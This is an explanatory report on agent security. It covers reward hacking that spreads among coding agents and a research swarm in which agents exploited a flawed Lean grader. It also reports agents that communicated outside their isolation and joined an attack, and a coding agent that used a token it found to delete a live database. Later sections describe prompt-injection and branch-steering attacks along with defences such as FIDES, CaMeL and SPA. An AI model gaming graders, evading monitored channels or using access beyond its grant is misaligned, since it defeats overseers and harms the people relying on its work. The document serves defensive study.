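Vaid's agents mostly encountered cheats as code in a shared file. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested other ways cheating could spread. They trained small open models on coding tasks with a flawed grader until the models learned to cheat it, then made two of these models teammates of agents without this training. The teammates' code came from other tasks, so an agent could copy their strategy but not their answers.

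Hu and colleagues found that many models cheated after reading examples of cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions after reading three examples from one of the small models, and in 84.9% after reading ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Vaid found roughly the reverse, with the OpenAI models copying cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 not copying them, but the two studies used different model versions and tasks. GPT-5.5 also became less resistant when Hu and colleagues returned the grader's error messages and let it try again. Among tasks it had failed at first, it then cheated on 14.5% with three examples and 24.9% with ten. A developer choosing a model can't assume that one that resisted copying in one such test will resist in another.

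The cheating strategy also spread through shared memory. In that experiment, the cheating agent and the target solved the same new task in each round and recorded their code and the grader's verdict in a memory the target could consult later. The strategy spread through plans as well, even though they contained advice in ordinary language. When a cheating model wrote the plan, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on 13% to 20% of problems and Llama-3.3-70B on 16% to 41%, depending on how much feedback the agents received. With a planner that did not cheat, no model cheated on more than about 1%. A plan can therefore give full authority to a bad example, just as it can to a false diagnosis.

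Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common as each agent learns from the accepted work of the one before. Let x_t be the share of cheats among accepted submissions at step t. While that share is small,

x_{t+1} ≈ R · x_t, with R = k · θ / u

where k is the number of earlier submissions an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one cheat among them, and u is its chance of success when it has read none. An agent has a chance of about k · x_t of meeting a cheat, and it then copies it with probability θ. Dividing by u gives the share of cheats among everything the grader accepts. If R is above 1 the cheat spreads, and if it is below 1 the cheat dies out.

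For example, suppose agents read five submissions each and copy a single cheat 10% of the time. If they solve 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.63 and the cheat fades. If they solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and it spreads, because hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats in the record. This threshold differs from the one for false claims in shared context, which depends on who reads whom. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard ones, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had gone, and it grew in one set of chains running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Code comments justifying the cheat also became more frequent and more persuasive. The accounts job is a hard task, since the company calls in an agent only after the usual restart has failed.

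### A swarm that cheated unprompted

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and Hu and colleagues trained theirs. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind did neither in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), which began as an attempt to observe how agents collaborate.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agents had a public message board, direct messages and a shared library. The system automatically copied every submission that passed the grader into the library for everyone to study. The instructions forbade cheating and threatened zero credit for it, but only the grader enforced this.

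In the first 57 minutes, the agents legitimately solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that made unproved conjectures pass as proved. It saved the discovery in its memory for future runs. The fraudulent proofs appeared in the library beside the real ones, and agents looking there for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it into their reference files. Within 27 minutes of the discovery, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

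Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, 9 without hesitation and 5 after first holding back. Another 24 refused and protested. The other 62 never noticed the exploit, because the problems ran out too quickly. More than a third of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit used it, so the overall rate of 14% understates how tempting it was.

Clark, in *Import AI 472*, relays the researchers' explanation of why the hesitant agents gave in. The agents saw fraudulent proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. The "accepted" label had a similar effect in Vaid's experiments. The agents were also losing problems to cheaters, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first and cheating took a fraction of the effort. Separating contexts would have weakened the influence of the accepted fraudulent proofs, but not the pressure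 to submit first.

### Open channels and common stores

Paglieri and colleagues prefer channels that people can monitor and audit, with graduated sanctions and rules that the agents help to make, over isolation. The channels that spread the exploit also let 24% of the agents expose it. Because everyone's work was visible, these agents could audit the library, alert others and file bug reports. The researchers also argue that isolation tends to fail. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they warn that agents without legitimate channels set up unmonitored ones.

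The argument about whistleblowing is weaker than it seems from the 24% figure, because the protests did not stop the cheating. According to Clark, the researchers' explanation is that nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library. But someone reading the complaints as they arrived could have stopped the run, and under total isolation there would have been no complaints to read.

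Yet warnings need only a message board and a reader, not a library that republishes every submission as soon as a flawed grader passes it. The researchers could have left the board and direct messages open while holding new proofs for a second check. Vaid's results support this arrangement, since warnings cut cheating sharply before the system had accepted the cheat and much less afterwards.

During such a delay, somebody must still be able to read the work, because the whistleblowers discovered the fraud by reading proofs in the library. Auditors with no problems of their own to solve could do this without gaining anything from a cheat. The second check must also catch what the grader missed, and Paglieri and colleagues consider repairs to the grader a cat-and-mouse game in which the exploiters have the advantage. Even an imperfect check would slow the spread, which matters when 27 minutes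 is enough to exhaust the problem set. However, honest agents would have to wait longer for genuine proofs they could learn from.

A warning can spread an exploit if it describes the method. One of the protesting agents filed a bug report that named the method. The organisers needed that detail to fix the grader, but posting it on the public board would have shown other agents how to exploit the flaw. In Vaid's experiments, the effective warnings named the faulty test and the rule. A sensible approach would send the details of an exploit to the people in charge and tell the other agents only that the check is broken. Neither Vaid nor the DeepMind team tested a system with all these parts, so the case for it rests on combining their results.

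The researchers' other objection, that agents build their own channels, has a serious precedent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared service, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson, writing a month later in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack.

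Isolation therefore has to cover every place where one agent can leave something that another will read. In the accounts job, these would include the ticket system, the configuration repository, the test copy of the database and any saved notes. The company could let agents read only reviewed tickets, give each agent its own test copy and keep new notes from other agents until someone has checked them. The agents would still need a way to report that a test is broken or that a rule makes their task impossible, and someone would need to read those reports while the agents are working.

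## Trust labels that limit what research can influence

The agent in the accounts job cannot avoid untrusted material, because the log it has to read includes customers' payment references. Information-flow control lets the agent read such material but limits which data may influence which outputs or actions. The runtime enforces these limits outside the model. It labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything derived from it, and checks the labels before running a tool.

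### The order on labels

Computer scientists worked out these rules in the 1970s, largely for military systems. The Bell–LaPadula model (1973) protects secrecy by giving every program and file a level, such as "confidential" or "top secret", and forbidding a program to read from a higher level or write to a lower one. Kenneth Biba's model (1977) reverses both rules to protect integrity, so that unreliable data cannot corrupt reliable data. Under its strict policy, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself, which would stop an agent from opening a web page. Biba also described a milder "low-water-mark" policy, which lets a program read anything but drops its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

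Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave such schemes a common mathematical form. The labels have an order, written ⊑, where a ⊑ b means that information may flow from a to b. Any two labels also have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both can flow to. The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The joins are:

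T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

An output's label is the join of its inputs' labels, so an output is never more trusted than its least trusted input.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes more detailed labels. Integrity labels list everyone who may have written the data, and secrecy labels list everyone allowed to read it. The join of two labels is the union of their writer lists or the intersection of their reader lists. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

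### How FIDES labels an agent's context

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that applies these rules to agents. In the simplest form of their method, the runtime keeps one label for the whole message list and follows four steps:

1. When a message arrives, the runtime joins its label into the context's label.
2. When the model requests a tool call, the call and its arguments take the context's label, because the runtime cannot tell which part of the window influenced the model.
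3. The runtime checks these labels against the tool's policy. A consequential call, such as a payment or an edit to a live system, must be trusted.
4. If the call passes, the runtime runs the tool. The result's label is the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.

This is close to Biba's low-water-mark policy, with the context window in place of the program. In the accounts job, it works as follows:

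| Event | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company orders the repair | T | T | None needed |
| The agent reads the live configuration | T | T | Allow |
| The agent reads the forum thread | U | U | Allow |
| The agent tests a longer limit on the copy | U | U | Allow |
| The agent asks to set the live limit to 300 seconds | U | U | Block |

The test result is untrusted even though it comes from the company's own system, because the agent chose the test after reading the thread. The runtime blocks the edit even if the thread contained no attack and had nothing to do with the 300 seconds. It would also block the restart and every other consequential action for the rest of the session. Researchers call this spread of restrictive labels "label creep".

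Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announces an experimental release of FIDES for developers, lists label creep among its limitations. It also states that the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label removes the protection without noticing.

Labelling the fields of a tool result separately reduces label creep. If the log keeps the job's own error codes and timings apart from the payment references, the agent could learn about the 60-second limit from trusted fields alone. But someone must decide which fields to trust. In one banking task that Costa and colleagues examined, the user wanted the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The labels marked amounts as trusted, even though anyone who can send a payment can choose its amount. The agent changed the password because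 one amount was large, without looking at the untrusted description.

### What the checks stop and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain GPT-4o agent, but none succeeded against any version of the agent that had the checks. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants an attack, so no attack could arrive with a trusted label. They also did not count attacks that only altered the text of an answer, although a false summary could still mislead a reader.

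The cost shows in the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| GPT-4o agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file blocks the payment. Travel tasks are less affected because many of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak nothing. The full version of FIDES makes up for some of the lost tasks by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans. On average, it completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent with checks, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1, so how many tasks are lost depends partly on how well the model handles the added mechanism.

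In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that such comparisons make the unprotected agent look too good, because in practice many products ask a person before every consequential action. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents using OpenAI's o3-mini completed without needing any approval. An agent that had to ask each time completed 24.3%, one that asked only when a label check failed completed 35.5%, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% because they told the model about the labels and policies, so it could plan around them.

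By this measure, label checks reduce the human attention needed to protect against attacks. But a person asked to approve an edit might also notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which no label check can detect.

### Checking each argument

An agent may take the text of an email from a web page, but it should not take the recipient from one. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a system that checks where each argument came from. It gives each argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector or control. Each role has a minimum level of trust and a list of forbidden origins. PACT ranks trusted constants highest, then the user's words, then tool outputs, then external material. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps the origins of both and the lower of their trust levels.

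In the accounts job, the edit needs a file path, a setting name and a new value. The path and name are targets and should come from the company. A number from the forum can reach the live system if the developer classes the value as content, but the runtime blocks it if the value is classed as a control. Checking each argument therefore leaves only one value for someone to decide whether to trust.

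Fan and colleagues first tested PACT in 17 scenarios, supplying the correct origin of every value. PACT completed all the legitimate actions and blocked all the attacks. Their simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL, a defence that plans before reading untrusted material, did not do both. This comparison understates what FIDES can do, because Costa and colleagues had already described a policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

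The researchers then ran PACT on AgentDojo with software inferring the roles and origins. On three of five models, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, compared with about 30% for CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% for an undefended agent. PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack on these models. On the other two, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another. The security scores are weak evidence because there were only 27 attack tasks and the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of them. The evidence that PACT completes more tasks than CaMeL is stronger.

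PACT does not stop an attack that gets the agent to call a dangerous tool with legitimate arguments. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore requires authority for the call itself as well as for its protected fields. The agent may use a build log to identify the file that failed, but not to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. Santos-Grueiro ran a coding agent through 400 sessions under these rules. It completed 231 tasks safely, and no call without authority passed the checks.

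### Endorsement

Agents investigate in order to act on what they find, so some untrusted findings must become trusted. Endorsement means deliberately raising an integrity label after a check. Its counterpart for secrecy is declassification, which lets more people read the data.

A person can endorse data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs for the agent, each of which needs a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once or approve ten calls separately. Endorsement saves effort and may reduce the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them. But it also makes any instruction hidden in the email trusted, whereas someone approving each call would at least see the action the instruction caused. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would answer correctly and did not test this.

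Ordinary code can endorse a narrower piece of data. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the model may propose a value, but the value stays untrusted until trusted code converts it to a standard form and validates it. The code then releases the value for one field only. For the accounts job, the company could accept any whole number from 60 to 600 as the download limit. A hostile forum post could then cause a bad choice within that range but could not change another setting or start another program.

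Costa and colleagues also base an answer's label partly on the form the answer is allowed to take. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text, although an attacker may still control that bit. Another option they mention is raising a document's label if a prompt-injection detector finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

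The model that read the material should not be able to endorse it on its own, since whatever misled the model about the content could also lead it to raise the label. Checking a value's form also doesn't establish that the value is right, since 300 passes the company's range check whether or not it fixes the download. A better check would use code the agent can't change to apply the proposed limit to the test copy and confirm that the download finishes.

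### Credentials found during research

A password or access token works for whoever holds it, including an agent that finds one while looking for something else. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records such a case from 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call Railway's interface. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token to manage web domains, and that the agent used it to delete the live database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. Railway later recovered the data.

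Neither account describes an injected instruction, and integrity labels alone might well have allowed the call, because a file on the company's own disk would often count as trusted. In Microsoft's worked example, a public bug report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents. The runtime labels the secrets private and blocks the post. But it also labels them trusted, so in a session that had read nothing untrusted, the integrity check would not stop the agent from using them. A secrecy check might not have stopped the call either, because a service is normally allowed to receive its own token.

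Under a stricter policy, finding a credential would not give an agent permission to use it. With PACT's credential role, the runtime could accept credentials only from its own store of secrets and reject any that a tool had read from a file. Fan and colleagues did not test this case, and an agent could evade the rule by running a script that reads the token without showing it to the runtime. The company therefore also needs tokens with only the permissions their purpose requires. Railway instead limited the damage from deletions. Its interface used to delete data immediately, but now keeps deleted data recoverable for 48 hours.

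### Influence that leaves no copy

Any method more precise than labelling the whole context has to determine which text influenced the model. This is harder than in ordinary software, where a tracker can follow a value through the computer's memory. A model may paraphrase a web page until none of its words remain, or be influenced by the page without repeating any of its content. For example, if the agent restarts the job before making a backup because of the forum thread, the restart command will contain nothing from the thread.

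Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between influence and support. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, so a record of what influenced a decision does not show that the decision was sound. PACT's results show that even recording influence is hard. On 20 real tools, its software assigned 87.1% of roles correctly but only 77.4% of origins. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when PACT stopped tracking origins from one step to the next.

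Actions can leak secrets in the same indirect way. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who mixes true and invented records in a shared document and asks an agent to clean it up. The attacker learns which records are true by seeing which ones the agent refuses to delete. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, intercepts every write outside the model's context and has an isolated model compare the proposed output with the protected records. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the protected items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

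*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs influence from the agent's logs after a run. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did, and keeps the labels on stored material so that it can connect one session to a later one. For each sensitive call, it looks for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge, without rerunning the agent, whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect source had contained something neutral.

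The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted material influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Their FIDES baseline found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. On two older benchmarks of unsafe actions, the two systems performed equally or nearly so.

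This gap is weak evidence of which system would prevent more attacks. The baseline looks for known paths from a source tool to a sensitive tool. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, treats the whole context as untrusted once the model has read untrusted material, so it can block a decision influenced by that material without detecting the influence. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it did not recognise their tools. Its false alarms are more informative because they show how often a rule based on possible influence flags a harmless run.

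NeuroTaint's main results also come from agents running on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the share of cases found fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the sensitive call, which leaves nothing for the auditor to find. The benchmark still counts these cases as misses.

Because NeuroTaint works after the run, it cannot stop an email, a payment or an immediate deletion. It can help the company find which changes and saved notes came from a bad source, and show where a policy is too loose or too strict. How much it limits damage depends on whether the action is reversible. The company could save a database if it ran the audit within Railway's 48-hour window, but if the audit found a leaked password, the company could only change it.

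## Planning without reading untrusted material

When the agent in the accounts job read the forum thread, FIDES's label rules stopped it from editing the live configuration. A different design splits the work between two models. The model that chooses the actions never sees the thread, so its context stays trusted no matter how much the other model reads.

### A planner and a quarantined reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this split. A planner, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and moves data between the two. To summarise the user's latest email, they work as follows:

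1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names a variable, VAR1, to hold it.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text in VAR1 without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise VAR1, and the controller inserts the email's text into that request.
5. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the planner only that it is ready.
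6. The planner asks the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. Its reply is stored in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool or to another quarantined call. The planner cannot read the variable itself because, according to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), doing so could expose it to an injection.

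Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may sort text into fixed categories, and the controller may show the planner the result after checking that it is one of those categories. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the exception to numbers and yes-or-no answers. The paper's shopping agent needs to know what customers think of a product, but a review could contain an injection. The quarantined model therefore gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner works from the median scores and the number of reviews.

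Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that leaked untrusted text to the planner would also undo the protection. Even without such a mistake, a person still sees the summary and might be persuaded by it to paste private data into an attacker's website.

### A plan written as code

The split also leaves the data used in the plan open to manipulation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The planner writes a correct plan to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and a line planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then follows its plan and sends the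 document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this flaw and built CaMeL (2025) to fix it. Willison explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole job as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables came from which others, so an address taken from an email counts as coming from that email. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy. For example, it might send a message to a trusted address immediately but ask the user before sending one to any other address.

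In the accounts job, the planner could write this program from the company's order and a list of tools:

```
log = read_log("accounts job")
cause = ask_reader("Why does the job stop?", log,
                   answers=["too_slow", "bad_line", "other"])
if cause == "too_slow":
    set_config("download_limit_seconds", 300)
    restart("accounts job")
elif cause == "bad_line":
    set_config("unreadable_lines", "skip")
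    restart("accounts job")
else:
    report("Cause not found")
```

The function `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, and the interpreter rejects any reply except the three listed answers. The agent cannot edit the ledger, whatever customers type into their payment references, because no line of the program edits it. A policy could also require that the setting and its new value come from the company or the planner, as they do here.

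In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 41.5% of cases against an undefended agent and in none against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. To save computation, they gave CaMeL's planner three attempts instead of the usual ten. They report that the completion rate in CaMeL's own paper is about 35%.

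Stronger models have not eliminated this drop in completed tasks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its data-flow policies and 13 to 17 without them. On these tasks, the policies reduced completion far more than planning without reading untrusted material did. CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks even without the policies, so the test shows how much they reduce task completion but not what they prevent. The policies are meant for cases like Bob's address, where an attacker changes a value without changing the plan.

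### How much an answer can carry

A designer can calculate an upper limit on how much information the quarantined model can send to the planner. If the planner can receive N different messages, each one carries at most log₂ N bits. For a text of n symbols from an alphabet of size V, the limit is n · log₂ V bits.

| What the planner receives | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name of a hidden variable | log₂ 1 | 0 bits |
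| A yes-or-no answer | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three causes | log₂ 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | log₂ 121 | 6.9 bits |
| A hint of 100 printable characters | 100 × log₂ 95 | 657 bits |
| A free summary of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 | 200 × log₂ 100,000 | 3,322 bits |

Ordinary prose carries much less than the maximum because it is predictable, but an attacker does not have to write ordinary prose. A free summary has ample room for an instruction, unlike a choice between three causes. Capacity adds up over repeated calls, so ten such choices can carry about 16 bits. A number needs a range as well as a type, because an integer of unlimited length could encode a whole message in its digits. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain a command, though they cap the length of lists to prevent this kind of encoding.

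The measure covers only how many different messages can get through, not what each one causes. In the program above, the answer "bad_line" makes the job skip any line it cannot read. A customer could write a payment reference that looks like a parsing error in the log, and the quarantined model might then return that answer. The job would restart, skip any payments it could not read and post an incomplete day to the ledger. The attack needs no instruction and fits within 1.6 bits. Reducing the three answers to two would not help if "bad_line" were still one of them, so the company has to check what the worst branch in the plan would do as well as how many bits can get through.

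### Attacks that stay inside the plan

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering and adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plans include routine steps such as finding and closing a cookie notice. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked it and opened a site the attacker had chosen. Checking the quarantined model's answer against the page's code or with a second model did not reliably prevent such attacks.

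*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for measuring these attacks. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner, so separating the planner gave almost no protection. Both agents read the screen with a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and a stronger model might be harder to deceive.

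Before the agent reads anything, their defence, COBRA, has the planner limit which sites, tools and values each branch may use. Software outside the models checks every web request and tool call against these limits. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on tasks without attacks. But COBRA does not establish that an answer is true, so an attacker's false answer can still select a branch if the resulting actions stay within that branch's limits. In the accounts job, the company could restrict the "bad_line" branch to the test copy, where a false answer would waste time but leave the ledger correct.

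The pattern therefore guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan. This guarantee holds only if the request and tool descriptions are trustworthy and the controller has no leaks. It does not ensure that the extracted facts are true, and Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading input from the attacks they try to stop. The quarantined model can also misread an accurate log, so the plan still needs a step that tests a proposed cause before the agent acts on it.

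### One plan for each request

When an agent works for the same user over several days, a later planner may also read untrusted text that an earlier run saved. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and stores its details. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If Tuesday's planner reads the stored details, an instruction hidden in them can change the plan. Even if the planner doesn't read them, the payment may go to an account number that an attacker wrote.

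SPA stores each result with its trust and secrecy labels and a description of what it represents. The planner that produced the plan wrote the description without having seen the value. A later planner sees only the description, for instance that the item is an invoice with an amount and an account number. Its plan can include a step that retrieves the value along with its original labels.

A plan in SPA can only retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch or loop. A checker follows the labels through the whole plan before any of it runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the request fails, and SPA does not send the planner the reason or let it retry. Girrens and Wang chose this because a planner that received error messages or results could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed, and because untrusted results could influence the revision.

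The checker also takes into account how a branch's condition influences the actions inside the branch. In the program for the accounts job, the planner wrote the value of 300 seconds itself, so a policy that checked only arguments would allow the edit. SPA would reject it because the decision to make the edit depends on an answer drawn from an untrusted log. This rule prevents branch steering from triggering consequential actions, but it also blocks the repair.

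Girrens and Wang tested how often this happens by running SPA on 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.4 nano, then splitting the same tasks into sequences of two to five requests.

| SPA setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
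| Successive requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With the checks on, about 53% of single-request runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. Attacks rarely succeeded even without the checks, so fixing the plan in advance may provide most of the protection here, although the comparison includes no undefended agent. SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks on the fully protected version.

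Hiding stored values from the planner only slightly reduced performance. When an earlier request had stored the right item, later plans retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without the label checks and 89.9% with them. Showing the planner the values raised task completion without the checks from 62.5% to 65.9%, and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%. The security benefit is harder to judge from these figures because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, their attack only weakly tests instructions that lie dormant until a later request.

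### When each finding decides the next step

A plan written in advance needs a branch for every situation that might arise. An investigation with ten successive questions, each with three possible answers, has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible paths. Real programs can merge many of these paths but still grow quickly. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for operating a desktop computer averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half of the steps in the desktop plans were fallbacks that did not run.

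Planning without reading untrusted material also lowers performance when the model stays the same. Zingrillo and colleagues gave each agent up to five attempts at each of 361 desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Kimi K2.5 completed 42.1% and 25.5%, respectively. Having the planner write five plans and merge them recovered some of the lost performance. Of 55 tasks that COBRA had solved only on a later attempt, merged plans solved 27 on the first.

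This approach suits desktop tasks relatively well, because a planner can prepare for common problems such as cookie notices and failed clicks. But investigators often do not know the possibilities in advance. The program for the accounts job looks sensible partly because its author already knew that the download was too slow. A planner that started from the original agent's two wrong theories would have written branches for database connections and file formats, and the run would have ended with "Cause not found".

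Someone then has to write a second plan, which will be better than the first only if the planner has learned something. If the planner reads the log or a free-text summary of it, untrusted text can shape the new plan, which runs with full authority. The split had prevented this influence. Giving the planner only answers from a fixed set limits the influence in each round, but an attacker who controls several answers can still influence which plans the planner writes next. SPA prevents this by refusing to replan. The user can make a new request, but if they base it on what the agent displayed, the untrusted material reaches the planner through them.

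### Letting the planner or the reader do more

An alternative is to let the planner read untrusted material only when the task requires it. FIDES lets its planner open a hidden variable, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted. Prudentia, the policy-aware agent that Kolluri and colleagues built at Microsoft, makes its planner weigh that tradeoff. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to call a planning tool and explain why it needs the contents and what actions it intends to take next. It then either asks the user to endorse the material or opens it without endorsement. Asking would waste the user's time if no consequential action will follow.

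On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions over the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. The count includes only completed tasks, so an agent could lower it by failing more often, but the completion rates were close, at 73.2% and 75.7%. With o3-mini the gain was small: Prudentia needed about 17 decisions and FIDES 18.8, while an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2.

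Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites. No attack on Prudentia succeeded, whereas attacks hijacked the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. However, the user in those tasks only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent had no need to read the untrusted text. An agent looking for the cause of a fault has to read such text, so the relevant part of Prudentia is the endorsement request, in which the agent asks for approval, and these tests never required one.

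Zhou and colleagues instead give the reader tools. In their system, ELBA, an agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can check which outside effects a program may have. ELBA runs a program only if it passes this check. A program can read something and then start a sub-agent, which writes the next program based on what the first one found. The sub-agent inherits its parent's restrictions, and the parent can add more but not remove any.

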